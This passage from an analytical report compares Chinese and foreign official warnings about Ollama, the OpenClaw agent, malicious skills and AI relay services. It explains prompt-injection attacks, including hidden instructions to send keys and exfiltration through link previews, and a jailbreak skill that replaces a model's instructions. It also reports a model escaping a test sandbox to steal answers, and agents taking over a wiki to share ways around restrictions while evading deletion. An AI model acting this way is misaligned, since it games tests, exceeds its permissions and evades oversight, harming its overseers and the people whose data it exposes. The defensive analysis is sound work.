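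The forecast appears to have been right. In June 2026 Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reported a growing number of campaigns that impersonated ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude. CVERC's round-up for July 2026 lists AI software among the popular programs that malware imitated, along with messaging, office, shopping and gaming apps, web browsers and tools for setting up a computer. It also warns of fake tools for activating pirated operating systems, forged documents about redundancies and misconduct, and fake summer-course apps aimed at parents and students.

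CVERC did not publish the number of samples in each category, so the round-up does not show whether AI programs, though a familiar disguise, had become a common one. Monthly counts would help, especially alongside download figures for the genuine apps. If the number of fakes grew only as fast as the real apps' user numbers, criminals would be treating AI like any other popular product.

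## Official warnings about AI agents such as OpenClaw

In March 2026, a year after the notices on Ollama, CNCERT/CC and the Notification Centre each issued a notice about the AI agent OpenClaw. Both agencies warned of familiar problems, such as open ports and known software flaws. They also warned of dangers that Ollama does not pose by itself, which arise because OpenClaw can act on what its model reads.

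### What OpenClaw does

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, dates OpenClaw's release to November 2025. Users message it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and it can draft emails, coordinate schedules or gather research from several websites.

The agent works in a loop. A language model reads the user's request and chooses an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The model then chooses another action, until it treats the task as finished. Because OpenClaw carries out actions, it needs far more access than a chatbot. Jiang reports that CNCERT/CC noted the agent can reach local files, call other services' APIs and install extensions.

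Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported on 29 January that the program had collected more than 85,000 stars, a form of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week. Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax offered one-click installation in China, where users call running the program "raising lobsters" after its logo. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) adds that a development zone in the city of Hefei was offering OpenClaw projects up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in computing vouchers.

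Someone who installs the agent with one click on a rented cloud machine may never see its settings, so the provider's choices largely determine whether strangers can reach it. Other users paid people they found on social media to install it. *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, an alert from the Shanghai university 上海建桥学院, warns that such installers could plant malware or copy the user's API keys.

### CNCERT/CC's notice of 10 March

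The state broadcaster CGTN lists four dangers from CNCERT/CC's notice. The least familiar is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, a user might ask OpenClaw to summarise a supplier's web page that contains an order, in white text on a white background, to send a file of secret keys to the attacker. The user cannot see the order, but the model receives it along with the user's request and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only summarise. If the model follows the order, the agent sends the keys itself. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't prevent this, because the agent makes an outgoing connection.

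The Hacker News describes a variant that the security company PromptArmor found in February. Hidden instructions lead the agent to write a link that contains the user's data. A chat app such as Telegram automatically opens the link to show a preview, which sends the data to the attacker before the user clicks.

CNCERT/CC also warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand a request and delete emails or production data. Malicious skills (OpenClaw extensions) could steal keys or add the machine to a botnet. Attackers could also exploit publicly known flaws in OpenClaw.

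CNCERT/CC said improper installation and use had already caused serious problems, but CGTN's account gives no victims, dates or numbers. Press stories vary in how much they have to do with AI. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) mentions a user whose agent sent hundreds of messages after gaining access to iMessage. Liao and Chen describe an OpenClaw user who exposed a browser to the internet through a remote desktop and nearly lost a credit card's whole limit to fraud, though the open remote desktop would have been dangerous even without the agent.

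CNCERT/CC advised users to keep OpenClaw's management port off the public internet, require a login and install OpenClaw updates promptly, much like the advice in the Ollama notices. It also advised them to run OpenClaw in a container, keep a log of its operations, avoid storing keys in plain text, and turn off automatic updates for skills. Automatic skill updates are a risk because the author of a harmless skill can make it malicious in a later version.

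Within two weeks, on 11 March, the industry ministry's vulnerability platform published more guidance, which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) calls "six dos and six don'ts". Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the ministry consulted agent providers and security firms, and that the forbidden practices include using unofficial copies and installing skills that require passwords.

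On 22 March, CNCERT/CC and the Cyberspace Security Association of China told individuals to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers and not to give it sensitive personal data, according to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026). Following this advice would remove much of the program's appeal, because an assistant that answers its owner's email can hardly avoid handling personal data.

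### What the Notification Centre counted

The Notification Centre's notice of 13 March reports more than 200,000 installations worldwide. According to the Chinese text on the news site Huanqiu, it also gives a "public exposure" rate of 85 percent, but does not explain what this is a percentage of. If the Centre found the 200,000 installations by scanning the internet, all of them were exposed, so the 85 percent must refer to some other total. The ministry's claim that nearly 90 percent of private AI servers lacked protection has a similar weakness.

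Other counts differ widely. *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, from 厦门大学嘉庚学院, a college in Fujian province, cites a February count of more than 135,000 by the company SecurityScorecard. The Shanghai university gives more than 340,000 and attributes the figure only to public monitoring data. The July Censys scan implies fewer than 57,000. Censys may have defined an installation more narrowly than the Centre did, so its lower figure does not show that the notices persuaded owners to close their ports.

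The Centre says that by default OpenClaw listens on all of a machine's network addresses and admits remote users without a login. This would make it less safe than Ollama, which normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. But the Shanghai university attributes the open setting to older versions. If it is right, the Centre presented an outdated default as the current one, and the number of exposed machines would depend partly on how many owners had updated.

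In the notice, the Centre also counts 258 published flaws in OpenClaw. Of the 82 most recent, it rates 12 as critical and 21 as high-risk. It also reports that 336 of 3,016 skills (packages made for AI agents) on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, contained malicious code. The Centre gives this share as 10.8 percent, but 336 is 11.1 percent of 3,016, so the numbers may come from two slightly different counts.

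The Centre also reports that 2.9 percent of the skills, or about 87 if the sample was the same, fetched material to execute from an outside address each time they ran. An administrator could inspect such a skill before installing it and find nothing wrong, because whoever controls that address can change the skill's behaviour afterwards. The Centre does not say who examined the skills.

Finally, the Centre warns that the agent may exceed its permissions, ignore its user's instructions and delete data. The notice doesn't say how often this has happened or give any examples. Unlike open ports, an agent's misunderstanding of its owner can't be detected by an outside scan.

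### Restrictions in government offices and banks

On 11 March, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by The Star that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in recent days warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some employers banned the program, even from personal phones connected to the company's network, while others required approval before use. One person said the ban also covered the families of military personnel.

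All of this comes from people Bloomberg did not name. Parashuraman (2026), in *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the industry ministry did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. Several bank employees told Liao and Chen that internal bank networks strictly limited access to such agents, which offers some independent support. Some securities firms were meanwhile testing OpenClaw for research and reports. The evidence points to restrictions that varied between institutions rather than the general ban in Tom's Hardware's headline.

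The public notices cannot fully explain the restrictions. The "recent days" in Bloomberg's report probably include some before CNCERT/CC's notice of 10 March, and all of them precede the Notification Centre's notice of 13 March. In June the national financial regulator published guidance on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, according to a monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That guidance covers AI in general.

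Bloomberg's sources said that several organisations had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. These reports would reveal agents behind office firewalls, which internet scans cannot find. Bloomberg does not say whether anyone combined the reports into a national count.

### Malicious skills and relay services

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires them. On 9 June 2026, CNCERT/CC published *国家互联网应急中心预警：部分智能体Skills存在“越狱”攻击与恶意挖矿风险*, a notice that examines two skills.

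The skill "godmode" is meant to make a model answer any question. It replaces the model's standing instructions, disguises forbidden requests and tries several models at once. Unlike the victims of the fake DeepSeek app, people who install this skill know roughly what it does. CNCERT/CC warns that they may face prosecution for what they make or spread, lose a paid account, or leak private information through a model that has become unpredictable. The skill also changes configuration files on the user's machine.

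"Bonero-Miner" leads an agent to download a program that mines cryptocurrency, performing heavy calculations to earn coins. Mainland China bans mining (Chang, 2026, *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*). The program slows the machine and wears out its hardware. CNCERT/CC adds that users may unknowingly become involved in money laundering because the currency conceals who pays whom.

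The notice includes a list of other suspect skills, labelled the second in a series. CNCERT/CC thanks Tencent, Volcano Engine, Baidu, NSFOCUS and QiAnXin for technical support, so a later report by one of these companies would not be independent confirmation. Others can check CNCERT/CC's claims because it names the skills, but it does not estimate how many people installed them.

CNCERT/CC advises individuals to get skills from official channels, and companies to check each skill and allow only approved ones. The advice for companies is stronger because a marketplace can miss malicious skills. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five on ClawHub that the marketplace had not blocked, even though it had added two screening tools.

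The problem continued after the notice. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security had traced 487 code repositories to one campaign by 26 November. Only 20 of them were legitimate developers' repositories that the attackers had broken into, although the headline describes more than 480 open-source repositories as "fallen". Another 413 were surviving copies of malicious skills.

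The skills in this campaign imitated popular ones for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and still did what the originals did while malware stole passwords from Windows computers. The fake DeepSeek app used a similar trick by opening the real DeepSeek website. One of the malicious skills had passed three separate scans on a site that listed it.

On 8 June, the day before the notice on skills, the Ministry of State Security warned about relay services for foreign AI models. According to its *AI Transfer Stations*, a developer can use many models through one account and pay through a Chinese payment service, often below the official price. The ministry says these services also appeal to developers because they get around restrictions on network access and cross-border transmission.

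Every request passes through the relay, so its operator can read and store whatever the developer sends. The danger is greater with an agent, whose requests may contain the files it is working on. The model's replies also pass through the relay, and an agent acts on them. A dishonest operator could insert a command into a reply, and the agent might run it as if it came from the model.

The ministry told developers to use authorised platforms. The Star reports that many developers want American models because they are better at writing code. Developers have no official access to those models, so they may have to give them up if they follow the advice. The warning protects developers' data and also discourages them from sending it abroad, which the ministry listed as a separate concern.

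MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) presents the warning as a sign that Beijing is extending its scrutiny from AI developers to the services that connect them with users. The warning is weak evidence for that because it names no operators. It shows that the ministry considered relays a problem, but not how the ministry learned of the abuses or whether it was tracking them.

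### The August advice on AI that acts on its own initiative

On 5 August 2026 Chinese state media carried advice from the Ministry of State Security on avoiding the risks of AI that "makes its own decisions". 中国网's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026) attributes the advice to the ministry's WeChat account, and the state television version, 央视新闻's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), confirms the date.

The ministry based its advice on an incident in July. According to the ministry, OpenAI turned off some safety limits on its GPT-5.6 Sol model to test the model's hacking ability in an environment cut off from the internet. To get a higher score, the model found a previously unknown flaw and used it to gain network access. It inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, probably held data related to the test, and broke into a database there that contained the answers. The attack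 took tens of thousands of automated steps without human direction.

In this case, OpenAI set the goal, and the model chose a harmful way to reach it. This differs from prompt injection, in which an outsider gives the model hidden instructions. The ministry concluded that such attacks lack the fixed features defenders use to recognise ordinary attacks.

Its advice does not fit this danger well. The ministry told the public not to type identity or bank card numbers into AI tools, to limit the permissions they grant, to check what AI writes, and to keep state secrets away from online AI. These habits are sensible, but they would not have kept the model out of Hugging Face, because only OpenAI and Hugging Face could have done that.

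The post is also political. The ministry blamed the secrecy of closed models and wrote that investigators had to use a Chinese open model because leading American ones could not process the malicious material. Publishing a model's weights can help outsiders study it, but does not by itself reveal what the model will do when it has a goal and network access.

A post of 17 September gave more relevant advice. 央视新闻's *AI“劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛” 国安部披露细节* (2026) reports the ministry's account of AI agents linked to OpenAI that took over a German wiki for programmers in May and June. They posted more than 10,000 messages, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions. When administrators deleted pages, the agents made backups and directed one another to new addresses. The ministry advised users to limit agents' internet access and editing rights, to stop an agent that exceeds its permissions,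 and to keep records of what it did.

The ministry noted that agents can set up such a meeting place without the usual signs of an attack. Posting on a wiki that anyone may edit requires no malware or stolen password, so the methods that found Ollama servers and the DeepSeek trojan would not detect it. However, the evidence in both posts comes from incidents abroad, and the ministry does not describe any Chinese system that could detect the same behaviour at home.

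### Compared with the Ollama notices

| Issuer and date | Object | Evidence given | Main risks | Main advice | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNVD and Notification Centre, March 2025 | Ollama | Missing login, known flaws; no count | Misuse, theft or deletion of models | Close the port, add a login, update | About six weeks after DeepSeek released R1 |
| CNCERT/CC, 10 March 2026 | OpenClaw | Types of attack; no count in press accounts | Prompt injection, mistaken deletion, malicious skills, known flaws | Close the port, isolate the agent, control skills, update | About six weeks after its surge in late January |
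| Notification Centre, 13 March 2026 | OpenClaw | Counts of installations, flaws and malicious skills | Exposure, flaws, malicious skills, uncontrolled behaviour | Run it locally, add a login, limit its commands | About six weeks after the surge |
| State Security, 8 June 2026 | Relay services | General description; no named operators | Leaks, substituted models, backdoors | Use authorised platforms | Unclear |
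| CNCERT/CC, 9 June 2026 | Skills | Two examined examples and a list | Forbidden content, mining, leaks | Use official sources and approved lists | About four months after early reports of malicious skills |
| State Security, 5 August 2026 | AI acting on its own initiative | One incident at an American company | Escape from a test, attacks without human direction | Limit permissions, protect secrets | At most five weeks after the incident |

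OpenClaw poses some of the same risks as other badly configured services. The Ollama and OpenClaw notices both list an open port, a missing login and an unpatched flaw, and they recommend the same fixes. For OpenClaw, the Notification Centre again recommended allowing only local access, or using a reverse proxy with a login and a list of permitted addresses.

The new dangers remain even after an administrator takes all of these steps. Suppose the district office that secured its Ollama server installs OpenClaw just as carefully, with no open port and a login for every employee. A supplier then emails an invoice containing hidden instructions, and an employee asks the agent to process it. The agent could still send the office's records to the supplier, even though the email arrived by a permitted route, the employee had the right to make the request, and the software was up to date.

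The notices give ways to limit the damage from such instructions, but no way to make the model ignore them. The measures include isolating the agent and, as the Notification Centre advises, letting it run only commands on an approved list. If the list lets the agent read invoices but not send anything out, the hidden instruction fails, but the agent can no longer reply to suppliers either.

Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that unintended actions, data theft and unchecked components are risks with all agents, and that OpenClaw's broad permissions and lasting memory make them worse. Official bodies have also begun to treat these risks as general problems. On 6 November 2026 the China Industrial Internet Research Institute published a list of ten agent risks, including prompt injection and unauthorised action. On the same day the industry ministry brought devices sold with built-in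 agents under its rules for connecting equipment to the network, according to 极客网's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026), an article promoting a security product.

Monitoring the new dangers would also require different data. A hidden instruction takes effect while the agent is working, and perhaps only the user's own logs or the company that runs the model will record it. CNCERT/CC told users to keep these logs. The Notification Centre had asked Ollama users to report attacks to the police, but its OpenClaw notice, in the version Huanqiu published, contains no such request. The state would need such reports to learn how often prompt injection happens.

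### Popularity or a monitoring plan

The timing of the notices suggests that officials react to whatever has just become popular, which is a simpler explanation than a plan to monitor AI. The national notices about Ollama and OpenClaw each came about six weeks after a surge of interest. CNCERT/CC began its OpenClaw notice with the rise in downloads, and the Ministry of State Security introduced relays as services that had "quickly gained popularity". Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond very fast to new technology but that the adoption of agents was still outpacing them, according to Tom's Hardware.

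Not every warning fits this pattern. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Ministry of State Security published an article warning that false and biased material was contaminating AI training data. By Zou's account, no newly popular program prompted the article. It is evidence that the ministry is interested in AI itself, but not that it monitors training data for contamination.

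The work on skills is better evidence because skills exist only because of AI agents, whereas the scans for Ollama could have looked for any program with an open port. Somebody had to collect thousands of packages from ClawHub and examine what they would make an agent do to find that 336 were malicious. CNCERT/CC numbered its lists, which suggests that its own work on skills was more than a single response to the excitement in March.

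Officials may also plan their monitoring around popularity. A response centre with limited staff has good reason to ignore an agent with a few hundred users and examine one with hundreds of thousands, so the timing of a first notice cannot show whether the monitoring was planned. If the Notification Centre repeated its March count of OpenClaw installations every few months by the same method, even after public interest faded, that would be stronger evidence of lasting monitoring than a prompt notice about the next popular agent.

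## How cyber agencies elsewhere warned about the same tools

The Chinese notices are stronger evidence of a special Chinese AI programme if an ordinary cyber agency would have been unlikely to issue them. Suppose nine in ten ordinary national agencies would warn about a serious flaw in a program as popular as Ollama. An agency with a special AI programme would almost certainly warn too, so the programme would make a warning only about 1.1 times as likely, and the warning would be almost worthless as evidence of the programme. If only one in ten ordinary agencies would warn, the programme would make a warning about ten times as likely.

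Nobody has measured what share of foreign cyber agencies warned about these tools. A search for warnings finds only the agencies that published one, so it makes warning look more common than it is.

### The memory leak of May 2026

CVE-2026-7482, the Ollama flaw that lets a stranger read data from a server's memory, is a good comparison because agencies in several countries learned of it at about the same time. Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that the memory may contain users' questions, a model's standing instructions, secret keys for other services, and contracts or code that employees submitted.

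Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama's developers on 2 February, according to the timeline in Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*. The developers shared a fix on 25 February. The next day, Cyera's researcher warned them that operators would remain exposed if the developers released it without calling it a security update. The flaw received its CVE number on 28 April. For about nine weeks after the fix was shared, administrators had no official record showing that they needed it, and agencies that work from such records had none to pass on.

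In early May, the American and Spanish vulnerability registers published the same description of a memory leak in Ollama, in NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). In a warning on 7 May, ThaiCERT advised operators to update to version 0.17.1, put Ollama behind a firewall and a login, and check whether data had already leaked. Uganda's national response team, CERT.UG, rated the flaw "Red" in *Ollama "Bleeding Llama" Heap Memory Leak Exposing LLM API Keys (CVE-2026-7482)*. It also told operators to replace any keys that might have been in memory, which matters because stolen keys still work after an update.

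The Tainan Branch of Taiwan's Administrative Enforcement Agency, which collects overdue taxes and fines, posted a press account titled *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026), and the page's counter showed three views.

These warnings required little monitoring. ThaiCERT credits the trade publication SecurityWeek, and both ThaiCERT and CERT.UG repeat Cyera's doubtful figure of 300,000 exposed servers. Cyera sells data protection and used its advisory to announce that its products would cover Ollama. It also wrote that Ollama listens on every network address by default, which is wrong for an ordinary installation. Japan's register, which added the flaw on 12 May, describes the default correctly.

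### Agencies that handled the reports themselves

On 22 April 2026, CERT/CC, an American coordination centre separate from China's CNCERT/CC, published *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (VU#518910), warning of a similar leak with its own number, CVE-2026-5757. Both leaks occur during quantization, when Ollama stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory.

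CERT/CC sent Ollama's developers a notice on 9 February but could not reach them, so it published after 72 days without a fix. It advised operators to restrict or disable model uploads, accept models only from sources they could verify, and keep Ollama on local or trusted networks. The February update may also have fixed this leak, since the descriptions of the two leaks are so similar. However, NewMaxx (2026) treats them as separate findings in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* and considers it unclear whether version 0.17.1 fixes both. Administrators therefore had reason to follow CERT/CC's advice even after updating.

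A week later CERT Polska (2026), the Polish response team, warned about Ollama's Windows updater. It installed updates silently without checking that they came from Ollama's developers, so an attacker who could interfere with an update could install a malicious program instead. CERT Polska confirmed the problem in versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5. That range includes 0.17.1, the version ThaiCERT recommended, so Windows users who installed that version fixed the memory leak but still had the faulty updater. CERT.UG set a higher minimum for Windows, version 0.23.0, but did not explain why.

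Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say* describes how CERT Polska became involved. Researchers at Striga wrote to Ollama's security address in late January and got no reply. A maintainer acknowledged one message but then stopped replying, and CERT Polska took over after five weeks.

In both cases, outside researchers chose to examine Ollama, and the agency handled what they reported. CERT/CC notes that Jeremy Brown, who reported the leak, found it with the help of AI. As AI tools make flaws easier to find, agencies will have more flaws to publish in all kinds of software. A rising number of notices about AI programs, in China or elsewhere, could therefore reflect faster discovery rather than greater official interest in AI.

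### China's response to the same leak

Chinese registers listed CVE-2026-7482 at about the same time as the foreign ones. CNVD (2026) and CNNVD both date their records 4 May, but CNVD didn't receive its submission until 6 May, so it probably copied the date from the international record. This fits Edwards's finding that the Chinese registers largely mirror the international list.

The flaw that leaks users' conversations has a score of 9.1 out of 10 in Japan's register, but a copy of CNVD's record in an international database lists its severity as "low". CNVD had rated the missing login "high" a year earlier. The "low" may be a clerical error, but an administrator who sorted repairs by CNVD's ratings would have left the leak until last.

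No Chinese body appears to have issued a separate notice about the leak in May 2026. In March 2025, four bodies had warned about Ollama's missing login within weeks. The lack of a new notice is modest evidence that those warnings did not lead to continued monitoring of Ollama. However, officials may have thought the register entries were enough, or warned organisations privately. Their public attention had also moved to agents by then.

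The older advice still had some value, because an office that closed port 11434 to the internet in March 2025 was protected from outside attackers before anyone found the memory leak.

### Foreign warnings from before March 2025

The UAE officially warned about Ollama before China did. The UAE Cyber Security Council's *RCE Vulnerability in Ollama AI Platform* (2024), dated 25 June, covered CVE-2024-37032, the flaw that let attackers run commands on servers older than version 0.1.34. The council told organisations to update and to pass the warning on to their subsidiaries and partners. Spain's register had listed the flaw on 31 May, in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-37032* (2024).

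Other AI software also drew warnings before DeepSeek released R1. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2024), published in August, concerns llama_cpp_python, which also runs language models on a user's own machine. The agency urged operators to install the update with the highest priority, watch for intrusions and report any they found.

These warnings concern software flaws that an update can fix. None of them mentions that Ollama lacks a login or advises operators to close its port. OECD's *Critical RCE Flaw in Ollama AI Platform* (2024) comes closer, reporting more than 1,000 exposed servers that had not installed the fix. However, it is a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, and the OECD states that such entries do not represent its official views. No foreign government appears to have issued a notice about open Ollama servers before March 2025.

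| Date | Body | Problem with Ollama | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2024 | INCIBE | Code flaw CVE-2024-37032 | Register entry |
| 25 June 2024 | UAE Cyber Security Council | Code flaw CVE-2024-37032 | Warning |
| 1 and 3 March 2025 | CNVD and Notification Centre | No login on exposed servers | Register entry and notice |
| 22 April 2026 | CERT/CC | Memory leak CVE-2026-5757 | Warning, no fix available |
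| 29 April 2026 | CERT Polska | Windows updater | Warning |
| 4 May 2026 | CNVD, CNNVD and INCIBE | Memory leak CVE-2026-7482 | Register entries |
| 7 May 2026 | ThaiCERT | Memory leak CVE-2026-7482 | Warning |

CERT/CC later had an opportunity to warn about the missing login. The security company MicroSec reports in *Disclosure of Critical Vulnerability in Ollama AI Model Server* (July 2025) that it took the problem to CERT/CC, which gave it permission to publish. MicroSec does not explain why CERT/CC left publication to the company. CERT/CC may have regarded the missing login as the developers' choice rather than a flaw.

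China's early notice about the missing login is therefore better evidence of unusual attention than a notice about a code flaw would be. The rush to install DeepSeek gave Chinese officials a strong reason to act first. But scans have found that the United States, Germany and France have about as many open servers as China, so agencies there had a reason to warn too. They may have contacted owners through internet providers, which would leave no public record.

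### The OpenClaw warning by way of Thailand

On 16 March 2026, six days after CNCERT/CC's notice on OpenClaw, Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, relayed the warning in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). ThaiCERT cites The Hacker News, which had combined CNCERT/CC's warning with other findings, and did not work from the notice itself.

ThaiCERT describes the attack PromptArmor discovered, which uses link previews in chat apps, but doesn't name the company. The description comes right after ThaiCERT introduces CNCERT/CC's notice, so a reader would naturally credit the Chinese agency with the discovery. ThaiCERT also mentions the reported government ban. Bloomberg's report of that ban relied on unnamed sources.

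Agencies outside China also warned about OpenClaw. ThaiCERT issued a warning within a week, and Singapore's digital regulator published its own guide that year. CNCERT/CC may have prompted some of these notices, and ThaiCERT's warning is not independent support for what CNCERT/CC wrote.

### Warnings about the supplier

On 9 July 2025, the Czech cyber agency NÚKIB warned about DeepSeek's apps, website and API for another reason. In its *Warning* (2025), NÚKIB's main objection is that DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law, including a 2017 law that requires organisations to support national intelligence work. NÚKIB also cites China's 2021 rules on reporting software flaws, because the industry ministry shares those reports with the Ministry of State Security. The same rules help supply China's own warning system.

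The Czech agency NÚKIB exempts DeepSeek's open models from its warning if they run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. An office that runs R1 through Ollama with port 11434 open to the internet can therefore fall outside that warning, even though the Chinese Notification Centre addressed its notice to such offices. If the office closed the port and used DeepSeek's own website instead, only the Czech warning would apply.

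Some of NÚKIB's evidence is technical. The agency reports that DeepSeek's iPhone app sends some data unencrypted and uses outdated encryption with keys written into the app. Other specialists can check those claims, and DeepSeek can correct the defects. The legal argument is harder to settle because the laws show only what the state could demand of DeepSeek. NÚKIB considers it "highly likely" that China will use DeepSeek's products for intelligence, partly because of earlier espionage, such as a hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry that began in 2022. The agency also relied on classified information, which outsiders cannot assess.

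The Czech warning has more legal force than the Chinese notices. Organisations regulated under Czech cyber law must rate the threat "High" in their risk assessments, although NÚKIB, the Czech cyber agency, does not ban the products. NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025, most often by restricting it on government devices. China's State Security ministry raised comparable concerns about foreign suppliers when it warned about relay services for foreign models.

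In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, recommended in *Red Lines* that CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, issue alerts and advisories on advanced Chinese AI systems. CISA already sponsors CERT/CC's notes, which deal with flaws in particular products. The proposal would go further by making a system's country of origin a factor in whether it received a warning.

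CNAS also wants the Department of Commerce to assess Chinese models within 72 hours of release. By June the department had published three assessments, all weeks or months late. One is the source of CNAS's finding that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. If the weakness is in the model, it remains when an office runs the model on its own machine, as NÚKIB's exemption allows. Neither the Czech test of trust in the supplier nor the Notification Centre's advice on ports and logins addresses how the model itself behaves.

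### What sets the Chinese notices apart

Cyber agencies outside China also commonly rely on companies for information. Agencies in Thailand and Uganda repeated Cyera's figure, much as the Ministry of State Security may have repeated QiAnXin's "nearly 90 percent". Like the Notification Centre, the Belgian agency invited reports of attacks through its website, and the Emirati council asked recipients to share their findings.

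The German government also counts exposed machines. heise online's *BSI warns of many vulnerable VMware ESXi servers in the network* reports that CERT-Bund, the government's computer emergency response team, scans the German part of the internet for vulnerable services. It found about 2,500 exposed management pages for VMware ESXi, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. The Notification Centre made a similar count of installations of OpenClaw, an AI program.

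The number of Chinese bodies that issued warnings is more unusual. Five did so in March 2025, counting the Ministry of State Security, while the foreign warnings usually came from one specialist agency per country. Much of this difference reflects how China divides responsibility for cyber security, so more warnings need not mean proportionally more concern. China's police and intelligence service still played a distinctively direct public role. By contrast, NÚKIB drew on analysis by Czech intelligence services but issued the warning in its own name.

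Chinese warnings reach more people through state media than a small agency can reach through its website. ThaiCERT's page on the memory leak had recorded 746 views and its OpenClaw page 392, though these counters miss people who read about the warnings elsewhere. CERT-Bund announced its VMware count on the social network Mastodon, and the privately owned news site heise online reported it. In China, the state owns many of the outlets that carry a notice, so heavy coverage is evidence that officials wanted the public to hear a warning. It is not evidence that they had collected more data about AI.

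CNCERT/CC's examination of malicious skills is the Chinese work most likely to have been unusual. The foreign agencies' warnings about Ollama and OpenClaw contain nothing similar, though the US company Palo Alto Networks did comparable work. Five companies helped CNCERT/CC, so its examination was also partly private. The case that China was doing something unusual would be weaker if other national agencies had published notices about particular malicious skills in the same months, based on their own analysis.

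## How Chinese laws and standards classify AI security incidents

Since early 2025, China's leaders, lawmakers and standards writers have all called for closer monitoring of AI risks. Their texts are good evidence of what the state intends but weaker evidence of what it does, because most of the passages on AI neither require companies to act nor describe a method of monitoring.

### Calls for monitoring, and whom they bind

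In February 2025, days before the Ollama notices, the Communist Party's Central Committee and China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan for all kinds of emergencies, from floods to terrorism. The text printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) mentions AI security once, in a list of subjects that local governments and ministries should monitor. The list also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, crop pests, traffic and unusual financial movements.

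The plan has no separate category for AI emergencies. It groups network, data and information security incidents with industrial accidents, and assigns the national internet regulator to coordinate the response. If attackers shut down an AI company's service, officials would presumably handle it as a network security incident, as they would an attack on a bank. The plan gives instructions to governments and ministries but creates no AI duties for companies.

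On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that China should build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" in AI. The wording comes from CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation of the state media summary. A writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found it much more specific than earlier policy statements. Xi's speeches set priorities for officials but are not law. This one came more than seven weeks after the Ollama notices, so it cannot have prompted them.

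Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises stronger monitoring of AI risks. It also promises support for AI research and computing infrastructure, as Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports. The law is binding, but Article 20 is in a chapter on what the state will support and promote, so it creates no new obligations for AI developers, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI. Companies' duties to fix flaws and report incidents come from other articles, which apply equally to a shop's website and a chatbot.

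CNCERT/CC's plan to test AI systems may come closer to monitoring AI itself, because tests could examine how a model responds to an attack, which a scan for open ports cannot do. The agency announced the AI cybersecurity testing initiative on 18 May 2026, with guidance from the Cyberspace Administration and other government bodies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*. Digital Policy Alert files the initiative under testing requirements but lists it as "under deliberation", so the entry does not show that any company has to submit a system. If CNCERT/CC published results naming the systems and the tests, they would be evidence that it carries out such testing in practice.

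### The emergency guide for generative AI

The most detailed official text on AI incidents is a guide for generative AI services. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, opened a two-week consultation on a draft in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, so officials had begun planning for AI incidents before the attacks on DeepSeek and the rush to install its model. This suggests that officials don't only react to whatever has become popular.

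TC260 adopted the final guide on 15 September 2025 and released it a week later. The guide sets out recommended practice. The legal duty to report comes from the Cybersecurity Law and the rules made under it, although AI Safety in China describes the guide as requiring companies to notify regulators of significant incidents.

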